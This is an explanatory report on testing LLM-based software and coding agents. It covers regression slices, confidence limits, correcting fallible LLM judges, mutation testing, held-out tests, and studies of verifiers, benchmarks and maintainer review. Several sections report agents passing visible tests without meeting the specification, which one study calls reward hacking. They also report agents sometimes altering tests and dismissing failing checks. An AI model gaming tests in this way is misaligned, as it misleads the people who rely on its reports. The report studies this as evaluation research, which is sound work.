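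In ordinary regression testing, a single newly failing case points to a bug. Ma, Yang and Kästner (2023), in *(Why) Is My Prompt Getting Worse?*, showed why this doesn't hold for language models. They used five OpenAI GPT-3.5 models, all now obsolete, to label online comments as toxic or harmless, and treated each pair of models as a possible update. Across the updates, 10.9% of individual predictions went from right to wrong. Of the updates that improved overall accuracy, 88% broke at least one case that the earlier model had labeled correctly, so a gate that blocked a release over any newly failing case would have rejected them.

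Average accuracy did not show where the updated model had become worse. In the researchers' smaller collection, discussions from GitHub, 90% of the predictions that became wrong after the update concerned toxic discussions, which made up only 42.5% of the set. A moderator relying on the updated model would have missed more abuse. Ma and colleagues concluded that regression tests for language models should test slices of the data separately, with a threshold for each.

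The effect of an update also depended on the prompt. One update lowered accuracy by 9.6 points with a simple instruction but raised it by 5.1 points when the prompt also included two worked examples. A model update that improved results for someone else may therefore not improve them with the shop's prompt.

Slices bring back the problem of small numbers, and testing many of them makes a false alarm more likely. If the shop tests 20 independent slices, each with a 5% chance of a false alarm, the chance of at least one is 1 − 0.95²⁰, or 64%. The simplest correction divides the 5% by 20, so each slice has to meet a standard of 0.25%. Detecting the same fall within a slice then takes nearly twice as many cases. In a slice of ten messages with none fixed, at least six must break to meet the ordinary 5% standard, and all ten must break to meet the corrected one.

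The shop can partly avoid this problem by choosing in advance the three or four slices that matter most, giving them more cases, and letting only those slices block a release. If results get worse in other slices, the shop can send the support manager a list of conversations worth reading.

### CASPER

Running every slice after every change may also take too much computation, especially when each case takes an agent many steps. *CASPER* (Muse, Briand and colleagues, 2026) tried to predict, from a small sample of each slice, where a change had worsened performance. The study tested a coding agent on 500 real issues from open-source Python projects, so the software under test both contained a model and produced code.

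1. Run the old version on all 500 issues and keep the logs.
2. Compute ten measures from each log, such as the share of steps the agent spent testing its work.
3. Search for slices of roughly 5 to 19 issues on which the agent worked in similar ways and the old version solved nearly all or nearly none.
4. After a change, run the new version on one to four issues from each slice.
5. Rank the slices by how likely they are to have got worse, judging from the changes in failures and in the logs.

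The researchers tried this on two model changes and two prompt changes. They also had full results for both versions, so they could see which slices had really got worse.

| Change | Issues solved before | Issues solved after | Slices that got worse |
|---|---|---|---|
| Devstral Small 2 to Kimi K2 Thinking | 56.4% | 63.4% | 13 of 52 |
| Claude 4.5 Sonnet to Claude 4.5 Opus | 71.4% | 76.8% | 7 of 52 |
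| First prompt change | 56.4% | 50.6% | 28 of 52 |
| Second prompt change | 37.8% | 62.4% | 12 of 60 |

Three of the four changes raised the overall score, but each of those three made some slices worse. The same pattern appeared in 2023 with much weaker models and a much easier task.

Muse and colleagues judged the ranking by how quickly someone working down the list would find the damaged slices. On this measure, their method beat a random order by 8% to 34% with one issue per slice, and by 37% to 46% with four. But running four issues from each of 52 slices takes 208 runs, already two fifths of the full set. The figures also come from whichever variant of the method performed best for each change, which a team would not know in advance.

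The counts of damaged slices probably include some noise, because any rise in failures counted as damage, even one extra failure in a slice of five. The search also grouped issues by whether the old version had solved them. A slice in which the old version solved every issue can only stay the same or get worse, so a few lucky successes in the first run would look like damage later, even if nothing had changed. Running the old version twice would show how many slices get worse by chance alone. The shop can do the same with its refund assistant, which needs only one extra run.

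### When nothing fails

For the most dangerous cases, the shop hopes to see no failures. Suppose it has 30 messages about battery fires and the assistant sends every one to an employee. If the true failure rate is p and the cases are independent, the chance of seeing no failures in n cases is (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting this equal to 5% and solving for p gives a 95% upper confidence limit of approximately 3/n, which statisticians call the *rule of three*. Thirty messages without a failure are therefore consistent with a failure rate of up to about 10%. To lower the limit to one in a thousand, the shop would need about 3,000 battery messages without a failure.

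The same arithmetic applies to any requirement of 100%. One of De Jesus's gates tests an assistant that drafts messages to investors and fails it for a single prohibited phrase, such as a promise of guaranteed returns. Its special test set has ten briefs. A perfect score on ten independent cases is compatible with a failure rate of up to 26% on similarly tricky briefs.

In *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (1993), NASA's Butler and Finelli applied this reasoning to software that controls aircraft, which may have to show a failure probability of one in a billion over a ten-hour flight. Such a system would fail on average once in ten billion hours, so observing one failure would take more than a million years with one copy of the system, or 114 years with 10,000 copies running at once.

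Fixing each bug as it appears and extrapolating the improvement can still require an impractical amount of testing. Butler and Finelli applied this method to data from an earlier experiment. In one program, removing six bugs had cut the failure rate per input from 98% to under 0.1%. If the trend continued, the program would reach the target after 23 bugs had been removed, but finding the last of them would take about 340,000 years of testing.

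Butler and Finelli allowed an exception for systems that receive inputs rarely and can be tested quickly. With one input a day and a tenth of a second per test, testing takes 16 months instead of a million years. A refund assistant is closer to this than to an autopilot, because the shop can replay a year of messages overnight. However, Butler and Finelli point out that a tester must also determine whether each answer is correct, which slows down the test of a flight controller. For the refund assistant, somebody has to decide what the right action was, and that takes far longer than running the model.

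Researchers have since disagreed about where the limit lies. Littlewood, in *The Problems of Assessing Software Reliability*, agrees that anyone can scientifically justify only relatively modest claims of reliability. Ashmore (2014), in *The Utility and Practicality of Quantifying Software Reliability*, is more hopeful and shows that engineers can quantify reliability in at least one meaningful case, though probably not in every one. On either view, an evaluation set of a few hundred cases is too small to show that something almost never happens. For the battery fires, the shop would do better to add ordinary code that sends any message mentioning smoke or fire to an employee, and unit-test that code.

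### When the judge makes mistakes

The calculations so far assume that the graders are always right. Suppose instead that a model judge accepts 95% of the assistant's good replies, but also 20% of the bad ones. If 85% of replies are good, the judge accepts 0.95 × 85% + 0.20 × 15%, or 83.75%. If the assistant gets worse and only 80% are good, the judge accepts 80%, so a real fall of 5 percentage points is measured as a fall of 3.75.

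The measured fall is always the real fall multiplied by the difference between the two acceptance rates, here 0.95 − 0.20 = 0.75. The smaller fall is harder to detect. With separate samples, detecting the fall from 85% to 80% would take about 900 cases per version with a perfect grader and about 1,650 with this judge. In the second case, the judge's score matches the true rate of 80% only by coincidence. The same judge would score an assistant that was right half the time at 57.5%.

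Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, correct the score with a formula that epidemiologists developed for imperfect medical tests:

true rate = (p + q₀ − 1) / (q₀ + q₁ − 1)

Here p is the share of replies the judge accepts, q₁ is the share of good replies it accepts, and q₀ is the share of bad replies it rejects. For the first version of the assistant, the formula gives the expected value, (0.8375 + 0.80 − 1) / 0.75 = 0.85.

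To use the formula, the shop has to know q₀ and q₁, so people must label a sample of replies that the judge has also marked. In one example from Lee and colleagues, with a somewhat worse judge, about 200 labels narrowed the 95% interval only to ten points, even with unlimited further replies marked by the judge. That is far too wide to reveal a three-point fall. The researchers suggest labelling about ten good and ten bad replies first, then using the remaining labels on whichever type adds more uncertainty.

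A judge that makes mistakes can still tell which of two versions is better if it makes the same mistakes on both, but its mistakes may differ. Suppose the new assistant writes warmer, more fluent replies, and the judge accepts 40% of its bad ones, compared with 20% for the old assistant. If the true share of good replies falls from 85% to 80%, the share the judge accepts rises slightly, from 83.75% to 84%.

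Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, found a severe real example. Two models answered biology questions with known answers, and one was truly 4.8 points better. A judge, Mistral Large, scored it 12.7 points worse. Applying the correction formula with one set of error rates for both models widened that deficit to 33 points. The judge could barely tell the better model's right answers from its wrong ones, but did considerably better with the other model. These are poor judges on a hard subject, so the size of the error is probably unusual. Fiedler recommends measuring the judge's error rates separately for each model before trusting a comparison. The shop would therefore need new human labels whenever a change noticeably alters how the assistant writes.

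The judge can also be used to select cases for human review. GitHub recommends letting it handle clear, low-risk cases and sending people those where its confidence is low, its verdict differs from that of the system being evaluated, or a mistake would be serious. People also spot-check some high-confidence cases, because the judge's verdict may match the system's for the wrong reason.

### Faults that more cases do not fix

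A large set can give a precise estimate and still misrepresent real use. If the shop collects its random messages in July, few will come from people returning Christmas presents, and adding ten thousand more July messages would not fix that. Customers also adapt to the assistant. Once they learn that it asks for an order number, they include the number in their first message, so the old messages without one become less typical. Invented cases can cover these gaps, but nobody knows what share of real use they represent.

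Cases also become outdated. If the shop extends its return period from 30 to 60 days, every case with a delivery between 30 and 60 days earlier may have the wrong label, and the gate will count it as an error when the assistant follows the new policy. Anthropic notes that, as models improve, some cases become too easy to separate good versions from bad ones, and teams have to add new cases. These additions break the continuity of the scores. The question bank in *Automated Self-Testing as a Quality Gate* grew from 59 to 133 scenarios, and the success rate declined as the questions got harder. The shop can only compare versions fairly if both were tested on the same edition of the set.

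The third fault comes from using the set to improve the assistant. Suppose an engineer tries 20 prompts that all have a true success rate of 90%. On 200 messages, the best of them will typically score about 93% by luck. If the engineer picks that prompt, the gate will produce the same inflated score because it runs the same messages. Adding a sentence to the prompt to fix each failed message has a similar effect, because the score rises whether or not the sentence helps other users.

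The usual defence is a second set that the engineer never sees and that the shop uses only for the release decision. When the shop is testing a coding agent, it also has to keep the checks out of the files the agent can read. In Anthropic's example, the script deletes them from the agent's working copy before each run. Even a hidden set becomes less useful over time, because the engineer learns a little about its contents from every rejected version. The shop can replace the random part each month with newly labelled messages, which takes another few days of the support manager's time.

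## Experiments with planted faults and held-out tests

When a coding agent writes a shop's refund code, it usually also writes the tests, runs them, fixes whatever fails and reports that everything passes. The shop then has to decide how much to trust those tests. Researchers study this question with deliberately planted faults and with held-out tests, which the agent never sees. The experiments below all concern code written by a model, not software that contains one.

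### Planting a fault

Here is a correct version of the refund code:

```
def amount_owed(price, days, opened):
    if days > 30:
        return 0
    if opened:
        return price * 0.85
    return price
```

To seed a fault, a researcher could change `days > 30` to `days >= 30`, so that a customer who returns something on day 30 gets no refund. The test for an $80 item returned on day 12 with an opened box would still pass, but a test for day 30 would fail.

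*Mutation analysis* plants faults automatically. A tool makes many copies of the code, called mutants, each with one small edit, and runs the tests on every mutant. The mutation score is the share of mutants that make at least one test fail.

| Edit | Day 12 test only | Tests for days 30 and 31 added |
|---|---|---|
| `0.85` becomes `0.95` | caught | caught |
| `days > 30` becomes `days >= 30` | missed | caught |
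| `days > 30` becomes `days > 31` | missed | caught |
| `days > 30` becomes `days >= 31` | missed | missed |

No test can catch the last edit, because the shop counts whole days and the program still behaves correctly. Testers call such an edit an equivalent mutant and try to leave it out of the score. Without it, the single test catches one of the three remaining edits, and the larger set catches all three.

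The score is stricter than counting which lines the tests run. Tests of an opened box on day 12, an unopened box on day 12, and an unopened box on day 45 would together run every line of this function and still miss both errors at the 30-day limit.

*Boosting LLMs for Mutation Generation* (2026) warns that duplicate and equivalent mutants reveal no weakness in the tests, and that a mutant is informative only if it resembles a real bug. According to *Beyond Rule-Based Mutation Testing* (2026), reviewing the mutants that the tests missed often costs more than a cheap mutant generator saves, and engineers should treat these mutants as suggestions for better tests, not as proven defects.

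### Holding tests back

Suppose the agent sees three tests, the same three that run every line of the correct function, and writes this:

```
def amount_owed(price, days, opened):
    if opened:
        return price * 0.85
    if days <= 30:
        return price
    return 0
```

All three tests pass. A held-out test for an opened box on day 45 fails, because the function pays $68 when the policy allows nothing. The held-out test is fair because it adds no requirement to the policy. It only combines two rules that the visible tests checked separately.

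Planted faults measure how good a set of tests is, whereas held-out tests measure how good the program is. A builder can write a correct program and weak tests for it, so a study needs to report the two separately.

### Four gaps between intent and production

*Who Verifies the Builder?* (Sion and April, 2026) describes four gaps that together separate what people want from what the software does in use. The examples here come from the refund shop.

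| Gap | What may differ | Example | What helps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Requirement | What people need and what the specification states | The policy charges 15% for opening a box, even if the earbuds inside are faulty | A person approves what the software must demonstrate |
| Conformance | The specification and the program | The code pays refunds on day 31 | Tests and other verification |
| Evaluation | The visible tests and the specification | No visible test combines an opened box with a late return | Tests that the builder never sees |
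| Model | The assumed environment and the real one | The payment service times out and the program pays twice | Evidence from live use |

In symbols, a correct program P satisfies its specification S, and S together with the assumptions W about the environment guarantees the requirement R:

P ⊨ S and S ∧ W ⊨ R

Tests against the specification provide evidence about the first statement. Even a perfect set would not settle the second, so Sion and April assign the requirement and model gaps to human approval and to monitoring after release.

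They also list three ways a builder's own tests can mislead. The builder may work towards passing the tests instead of meeting the specification. It may misread the specification and make the same mistake in both the code and the tests. Or it may write correct code but test only the behaviour it thought of, so a later change can break the rest without any test failing.

### A verifier that starts afresh

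Sion and April tested whether a separate verifier does better. They used three small Python services, each with ten written requirements. They wrote the document and payment service themselves and had models from Mistral and Qwen write the other two, which handled room bookings and equipment loans. The services contained 46 seeded faults in total. Each fault was a local edit that made a correct program fail a hidden set of tests while still passing the visible ones.

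1. The builder, Claude Sonnet 5.5, received the specification and the visible tests. It wrote a program and its own tests, with up to five rounds of corrections.
2. A verifier in a fresh context, without the builder's conversation or tests, wrote tests from the specification alone.
3. The verifier then read the program and added more tests, including some aimed at mutants that its tests had missed.
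4. The researchers ran each set of tests on the seeded faults, leaving out any test that a correct program failed.

They repeated this five times per service. They also tried verifiers that did only the second step or only the third, and one that did both but used GPT-5.5, a model from another provider.

| Author of the tests | Documents | Bookings | Loans | All faults |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Builder | 77.1% | 84.7% | 93.3% | 85.1% |
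| Same model, specification only | 84.3% | 94.1% | 93.3% | 90.6% |
| Same model, specification and code together | 91.4% | 96.5% | 93.3% | 93.7% |
| Same model, specification first, then code | 92.9% | 100.0% | 93.3% | 95.4% |
| Other provider, specification first, then code | 72.9% | 91.8% | 90.7% | 85.1% |

Sion and April preregistered the comparison between the builder's tests (85.1%) and the full verifier (95.4%). The verifier caught 11 of the faults more often than the builder's tests did, and the builder's tests caught one more often. They caught the other 34 equally often. A split this uneven would be unlikely if the fresh verifier made no difference (p = 0.006 after correction for two comparisons).

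In the documents service, a payment request carries a key so that resending the request doesn't charge the customer twice. The key has to belong to the user, or it would stop working when the user logs in again. The builder programmed this correctly in every run but never tested it. In ten attempts, its tests never caught the two faults that tied this key, or a similar marker for paging through results, to a single login session. The verifier's tests caught them six times.

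Writing tests before seeing the code also revealed ambiguities. The researchers had deliberately left open whether an empty payment key was valid. The full verifier asked about this in all five runs, while the builder never did.

The improvement may not come entirely from the fresh context. The full verifier used about 126,000 tokens (the units providers use to measure and bill a model's text) on top of the builder's work, and it was shown mutants that its tests had missed. The builder might have closed part of the gap if it had received the same extra tokens and hints in its original conversation, but no condition tested this.

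The result for the other provider is even harder to interpret. GPT-5.5 caught 13 faults less often than the same-model verifier and none more often, but it also used only about 70,000 tokens. Because the study tested only one pair of models, it can't separate the effect of changing provider from the effect of using a model that is worse at this task. Different authors can also make the same mistakes. Sion and April cite a 1986 experiment by Knight and Leveson in which separately written versions of a program tended to fail on the same inputs.

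### The untested gate

The study doesn't show whether a fresh verifier would stop a bad release, because the builder's final program was correct in all 15 runs and the gate never had a bad program to block. The gate wrongly blocked the program in 14 of the 15 runs when it used the full verifier's tests, and in none when it used the builder's own tests.

Some of these blocks came from a defect in the researchers' test harness, the code that runs the tests. The harness failed to supply input values that some of the verifier's tests needed, so those tests crashed on every program. They made up 282 of the 323 verifier tests that the researchers had counted as invalid. The researchers excluded these tests from the detection figures, so the defect did not inflate the verifier's score. When they repaired the harness and scored the same tests again, the result was slightly stronger, at 11 faults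 to none.

Even with the harness repaired, the gate still blocked 8 of the 15 correct programs. Only 0.7% of the full verifier's tests were truly wrong, but one wrong test is enough to block a release. At that rate, a set of 100 independent tests would contain at least one wrong test about half the time. The shop would therefore need someone to investigate each block before treating it as a fault in the program. The builder can help with this, as it did in one run when it reported that the failing tests had never received their inputs and left its correct code unchanged.

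### What happens when the verifier reads faulty code

In Sion and April's study, a verifier that read the code from the start did slightly better than one that saw only the specification. But the code was correct every time, so any behaviour the verifier copied from it was also correct.

*SpecGuardBench* (Zhong, Chen and colleagues, 2026) gave four coding agents 291 written requirements from 13 open-source repositories, each with a program that was supposed to meet it. For each requirement, the agents had to write checks that would accept every program that met it and reject one that broke it. The violations were hard to find because the researchers kept only those that the projects' original tests had missed.

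When the agents saw a correct program, their checks caught the violation on 65% to 82% of the tasks and rejected correct code on 15% to 27%. The checks both caught the violation and accepted correct code on 45% to 63%. On a subset of 100 tasks, the researchers then showed the agents the faulty program instead, and this combined success rate fell by 19 to 31 percentage points. Claude Opus 5 caught 33% of the violations, down from 66%, because it tended to treat a failing check as an error in the check. GPT-5.6 Sol still caught 78%, down from 83%, but its checks rejected the correct program on 29% of the tasks, up from 4%.

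The instructions had told the agents to follow the specification, not the program. A fresh context is therefore not enough if the verifier reads the builder's code too early. The shop can reduce the risk by having the verifier write and finalize its tests from the refund policy before it opens the code, as Sion and April did.

### Programs that passed only the visible tests

Other studies did find that visible tests made programs look better than they were. In 2023, many researchers measured coding ability with HumanEval, a set of 164 short problems with an average of 9.6 tests each. Liu, Xia and colleagues (2023), in *Is Your Code Generated by ChatGPT Really Correct?*, raised the average to 764 with a tool called EvalPlus. ChatGPT wrote some difficult inputs, a program varied them, and the reference solution supplied the expected outputs. With the added tests, the largest drop in measured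 success among 26 models was between 19.3% and 28.9%, depending on how many attempts each model had.

One problem was to return, in sorted order, the elements that two lists have in common. ChatGPT's solution sorted them correctly, then converted them to a data type that doesn't preserve order. With the few short lists in the original tests, the elements happened to come out in order.

Those models are obsolete, and problems this short are now too easy to reveal much. Sion and April's builder solved 19 of 20 problems from the extended HumanEval and a similar set, and it failed the other because a test required behaviour the problem hadn't specified.

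Larger programs leave more room for error. In *SpecBench*, Zhao, Srikanth and colleagues (2026) had agents build 30 systems, from a JSON parser (1,500 lines in its reference version) to an operating system kernel (110,000 lines). The visible tests checked one feature at a time, and the held-out tests combined features. Agents passed nearly all the visible tests, but one SQL database passed 100% of the visible tests and only 35% of the held-out ones. It could join two tables or group rows, but it could not group rows by a column from a join.

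The researchers measured the gap between the two pass rates in each run. The 90th percentile of this gap, which only one run in ten exceeded, grew by about 27 percentage points for every tenfold increase in the size of the reference program. Size explained only about a fifth of the variation, but the largest gap was 21 points among programs under 10,000 lines and 100 points among those over 25,000.

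Zhao and colleagues call the whole gap "reward hacking", which seems too broad. Agents sometimes satisfy or alter a test without meeting its purpose, but the researchers found that they rarely do so deliberately. Combining features is harder than implementing them one by one, so an honest builder of limited ability would also do worse on the held-out tests. The gap is still a good measure of how far the visible tests overstated the program's quality. Some individual figures are rough, since the SQL task has only 11 held-out tests.

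Human supervision didn't remove the problem. Zhao and colleagues also tested a C compiler that Claude Opus 4.6 had written under human guidance, with a well-known collection of more than 900 test programs used to check it during development. The compiler passed 97.8% of SpecBench's visible tests and 83.3% of the held-out ones. Nearly all the additional failures were on invalid programs that the compiler should have rejected, such as one that passes three arguments to a function that takes two. The programs used during development were all valid.

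Giving the agents additional visible tests helped only in some cases. When the visible tests also covered combinations of features, the gap for the SQL database fell from 35 points to 9, but the gap for the C compiler grew by 25 points.

Benchmarks built from changes to existing software have similar weaknesses. In *TestJack*, Yao, Wang and colleagues (2026) re-examined 4,487 attempts that had passed the tests of five coding benchmarks. One agent wrote tests for requirements that an attempt might have missed and kept only the tests that the reference solution passed. A second agent checked that the task had asked for the tested behaviour. By this standard, 34.4% of the passing attempts broke a requirement, and the share of all attempts that counted as successful fell from 50.6% to 33.2%. The correction could only lower this share, because Yao and colleagues did not look for correct attempts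 that the original tests had wrongly failed.

### Tests that reject correct work

Such wrongful failures are common too. SWE-bench Verified contains 500 tasks in which a model has to fix a reported problem in an open-source Python project without seeing the tests used to judge the fix. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) reports on a review of 138 tasks that the company's o3 model had not solved consistently. At least six engineers independently reviewed each task, and they found serious flaws in 59.4% of the 138 tasks.

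In 35.5% of the audited tasks, the tests required implementation details that the task didn't mention. One test imported a function called `get_annotation`, so any solution that used another name failed, even if it worked. In another 18.8%, the tests checked for behaviour that the task hadn't described. One set of tests came from a change that fixed three problems, but the model had received a description of only one.

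OpenAI chose to review tasks that a model often failed, so the 59.4% doesn't apply to the whole benchmark. It amounts to about 82 tasks, or 16% of the 500. If the reviewers were right, the share for the whole benchmark is at least that high.

OpenAI recommended that developers switch to the SWE-Bench Pro benchmark, then withdrew that recommendation later the same year. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* estimates that about 30% of the benchmark's 731 tasks are broken. An agent-assisted review marked 200 as broken, and a separate review by engineers marked 249. Many tests were too strict, but some were too weak and let incomplete fixes pass. The engineers named weak tests as the main fault in 9.4% of all tasks.

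Although these tests were independent of the model that wrote the code, they were often wrong because they had been written to check one particular change, not every acceptable solution. A team that holds tests back from a coding agent therefore has to check that each one follows from the specification, ideally by running it on several correct programs that work in different ways. Even sound tests don't cover everything, and maintainers reject some patches that pass every test.

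### When an agent runs the right tests

An agent can also run the tests that a project's developers have already written. Yang, Xue and colleagues (2026), in *Done, But Still Working*, examined 893 runs on SWE-bench Verified tasks in which such tests had passed when Qwen3.6-27B, a fairly small open model, ran them. In 52% of these runs, the agent had run the file or module where the hidden tests belonged, but the hidden tests were not yet in it. When the researchers added them, 28% of the patches failed.

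Choosing the right file probably helped a little, because 40% of the patches failed when the agent had run other tests from the project. Some of the 28% may have been correct patches, since the tasks come from the benchmark that OpenAI found flawed. Yang and colleagues used only tasks whose reference solution passed, but the tests could still reject other good solutions.

The agent repaired few of the faulty patches through further self-testing. After its first passing test, it ran another 18 commands on average, mostly more tests and cleanup. In the simpler of the two setups, 25% to 34% of the runs with a passing test had a faulty patch at that point, but only 2% to 6% later reached a correct one.

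### From planted faults to real ones

When researchers plant faults in a program, they have a complete list of the errors to be found, which they don't have for real software. They can run the builder's tests and the verifier's tests on the same 46 faults and see exactly which ones each set missed. The resulting detection rate is specific to those faults, programs and conditions.

Real faults may differ from the ones Sion and April planted, which were small edits to programs that already worked. An agent might leave out a whole feature or misunderstand what the customer wanted. They cite earlier research which found that tests that catch more mutants also tend to catch more real faults. That supports using mutants to compare two sets of tests, but it doesn't mean that a set which catches 95% of mutants will catch 95% of real faults.

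For *SWE-sweep*, Lieret, Ma and colleagues (2026) collected 4,068 real bugs from 100 open-source repositories and asked agents to find and fix as many as possible without hints. The best agent, GPT-5.6 Sol, fixed 4.7%. On a subset of 684 bugs, it fixed 75.3% when given the original bug reports, so most of the difficulty lay in finding the bugs. The faulty lines had gone unchanged for a median of 481 days in the versions of the code that the agents received.

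This isn't a fair comparison with the 95.4% in Sion and April's study. The repositories were far larger, the agents had no list of ten requirements, and they had to repair the bugs as well as detect them. The bugs had also survived each project's own checks, which makes them harder than average. Even so, a team with a large, old codebase should expect a detection rate well below the one Sion and April's study found for three small services.

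A detection rate also doesn't measure how many faults there are to detect. If 100 of the shop's next 1,000 changes contained a fault like the seeded ones, the builder's tests would miss about 15 and the fresh verifier's about 5. If only one change in 1,000 had such a fault, the verifier would prevent about one extra faulty release in 10,000 changes. At the rate in Sion and April's repaired results, its gate would also block more than half of the correct changes until somebody looked into them. The shop can estimate its real fault rate from past bug reports, though these include only the faults that somebody noticed.

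## Experiments on human and model reviewers

A change to the shop's refund code may pass every test and still have to wait for a colleague to review it. That review takes an engineer's time, while a model can review a small change in under a minute for about ten cents. Whether human review is worth keeping depends on what people find that tests miss, how closely they agree, and how often a model finds the same faults. The most detailed experiments cover the review of code that a model wrote. Older ones cover people checking AI output in general, which is closer to the support manager's job of reading the assistant's conversations.

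### What maintainers rejected

METR, a research organisation that measures what AI agents can do, recruited four open-source maintainers, the people who decide which changes enter a project, to review attempts at 95 tasks from SWE-bench Verified (METR, 2026). SWE-bench Verified is the benchmark of real bug reports whose tests OpenAI has criticised. Two of the maintainers work on the machine-learning library scikit-learn, one on the documentation tool Sphinx and one on the testing tool pytest.

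1. METR collected patches by five models, from Claude 3.5 Sonnet to GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5. The maintainers read 296 of them, most of which had passed the benchmark's tests.
2. It mixed in 47 patches that people had written for the same tasks and that the projects had merged at the time.
3. It uploaded each patch to a private copy of the project in its old state, without telling the maintainer where the patch came from.
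4. The maintainer accepted the patch or requested changes, gave the main reason, and estimated how close the patch was to being mergeable.

The maintainers rejected many patches that had passed the tests. They also accepted only 68% of the human patches, all of which the projects had merged. A rejection is therefore weak evidence that a patch is bad, so METR divided each model's merge rate by 68%. If the maintainers accepted 34% of a model's attempts, its adjusted rate would be 34/68, or 50%. The test scores need no adjustment because all the human patches pass the tests.

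On average, the merge rate was 34.9 percentage points below the test score before the adjustment and 24.2 points below it afterwards. Together, these two gaps imply that about 58% of the attempts passed the tests and that the maintainers accepted about 23%:

58 − 23 = 35 points before the adjustment

58 − 23/0.68 = 58 − 34 = 24 points after it

Out of 100 attempts, 58 passed the tests and maintainers approved 23. The adjustment adds 11 to the approvals to account for good patches that a strict reviewer rejected. That leaves 24 that passed the tests but were not good enough to merge, or about two in five of those that passed. METR summarizes this share as "roughly half".

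The adjustment uses the formula for a fallible judge with one error rate set to zero, since it assumes that maintainers never accept a bad patch. If they mistakenly accepted one bad patch in ten, the share of test-passing patches that deserved merging would fall from about 58% to 51%. The 68% baseline is also uncertain because it comes from only 47 patches. Its 95% interval runs from about 55% to 81%, which would put the adjusted gap anywhere from 16 to 30 points. METR's standard error of 2.7 points does not include this uncertainty. The gap is real on any of these figures, but the data don't support an estimate as precise as 24.2 points.

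The maintainers had three main kinds of objection. Some patches did not fix the reported problem or had bugs of their own, some broke other code, and some worked but were verbose or ignored the project's conventions. Better tests might have caught the first two kinds of fault, but tests mostly cannot detect the third, which became more prominent as models improved. Between Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Claude Opus 4, the share of mergeable patches hardly rose, but many attempts moved from failing the tests to failing only on code quality. Claude Sonnet 4.5 then improved mainly on code quality.

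Maintainers' fussiness about style doesn't seem to explain the whole gap. METR repeated the analysis with a lower bar, accepting any patch the maintainer considered more than 80% of the way to being mergeable. About 85% of the human patches reached roughly that level, and the models' results were very similar to those in the main analysis.

METR lists several limits. Each model had one attempt at each task and could not respond to comments, whereas human contributors usually revise their work until the reviewer is satisfied. METR therefore doesn't claim that the agents could not write mergeable patches, and it expects that better prompting would fix many of the problems. The maintainers could not use the projects' automatic tests and style checks, because these no longer ran on the old code, and they had to trust METR that the patches had passed a grader. At METR's request, they also ignored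 missing tests, which favoured the agents. The newest model was Claude Sonnet 4.5, now more than a year old. Current models probably do better, so the size of the gap may have changed a lot.

### How consistent reviewers are

The 68% is also a rough measure of how often reviewers agree. The current maintainers disagreed with their projects' earlier decisions on about a third of the human patches, though they rated those patches as 90% finished on average, so most of the disagreement seems to be about final details. Standards may also have risen since the original merge.

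METR gave each patch to only one maintainer, so the study doesn't measure how often two current reviewers would disagree. The adjusted gap was 18 points for scikit-learn, 23 for Sphinx and 43 for pytest. Sphinx and pytest each had only one maintainer in the study, so it isn't possible to separate the strictness of those projects from the strictness of their reviewers.

Inconsistent reviewers make code review slower as well as less reliable. If each change needed two approvals, and each reviewer independently accepted a good change 68% of the time, only 46% of good changes would pass on the first attempt. The rest would go back for revision, and some of those revisions would not improve the code.

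### FrontierCode

Asking maintainers to read every patch is too slow for a benchmark that has to score dozens of model versions. *Introducing FrontierCode* (Lu, Pan and colleagues, 2026) describes an alternative from Cognition, which makes the coding agent Devin. More than 20 maintainers each spent over 40 hours per task writing down what would make them accept or reject a change. Tests, automatic commands and model judges then apply those criteria to each patch, so FrontierCode can measure whether a maintainer would merge it without having one read it.

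Some of the checks address weaknesses in earlier benchmarks. One runs the agent's own tests on the broken code, where they must fail, because a test that passes there has not detected the bug. Another limits which files the patch may change. When a solution uses an unexpected function name, a model adapts the tests to it, which should prevent them from wrongly rejecting the solution, a problem OpenAI found in SWE-bench Verified.

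In one task, the agent had to send all of a program's warnings through a single new function. Claude Opus 4.8 used the function for the first line of a long warning and sent the remaining lines straight to the error output. The program prints what it should, so a test of the output passes. But if somebody later changes the function to send warnings to a log file, for example, only the first line of each long warning will reach the file. The maintainer had made this a reason to refuse the patch.

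Cognition's *FrontierCode 2.0* (October 2026) has larger tasks and puts more weight on requirements that the agent has to infer. For example, a bug report may describe a fault in one part of the code when a neighbouring part has the same fault, and a thorough agent fixes both. At launch, Claude Opus 5.5 scored highest at 45.5%, followed by GPT-6 Astra at 42.8% and Grok 4.7 at 28.6%.

A patch that fails any blocking criterion scores zero, and one that passes them all scores the weighted share of the criteria it meets. The share of patches that pass every blocking criterion is therefore at least as high as the overall score, and possibly much higher, so the score should not be read as the share a maintainer would merge. It is also hard to say how bad 45.5% is without knowing what a competent human contributor would score on a first attempt. METR's experience with merged patches suggests that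 a human would score well below 100%.

Cognition has a commercial interest in the subject, since it also trains a coding model, SWE-2, and advertised its FrontierCode score in *Introducing SWE-2* (2026). However, SWE-2 dropped from third of eight models on version 1.1 to sixth on the new version, 2.0. A more serious problem is that the tasks are private, which keeps them out of training data but also prevents outsiders from checking whether the criteria are fair.

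Building the benchmark also showed that experienced human reviewers had approved flawed code. In 80% of the tasks, Cognition's reference solution differs from the change that the project actually merged, partly because audits kept finding subtle cases that the merged code handled badly. In one project, an agent found a security vulnerability in the merged code, which Cognition reported to the maintainers.

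### How people check AI output

People who check AI output sometimes accept wrong answers they could have caught, which researchers call *over-reliance*. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (Jarmak, 2026), a review of 164 scholarly works and 100 practitioner accounts, covers several experiments on it.

In five experiments by Vasconcelos and colleagues (2023), people relied less on an AI's wrong answers when checking took less effort or when a mistake mattered more to them. Explanations helped only when they changed the effort of checking relative to the stakes. A paragraph explaining why the refund assistant refused a refund would probably not help the support manager much, but a link to the delivery record would let the manager check the date in seconds.

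Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021) tested steps that make people think for themselves, such as answering before they see the AI's answer. Unlike explanations, these steps reduced over-reliance on the AI in an experiment with 199 participants, but they did not eliminate it. The most effective steps were also the least popular, and they mostly helped participants who already enjoyed effortful thinking. A manager who chose review steps based on reviewers' preferences would therefore tend to remove the most effective ones.

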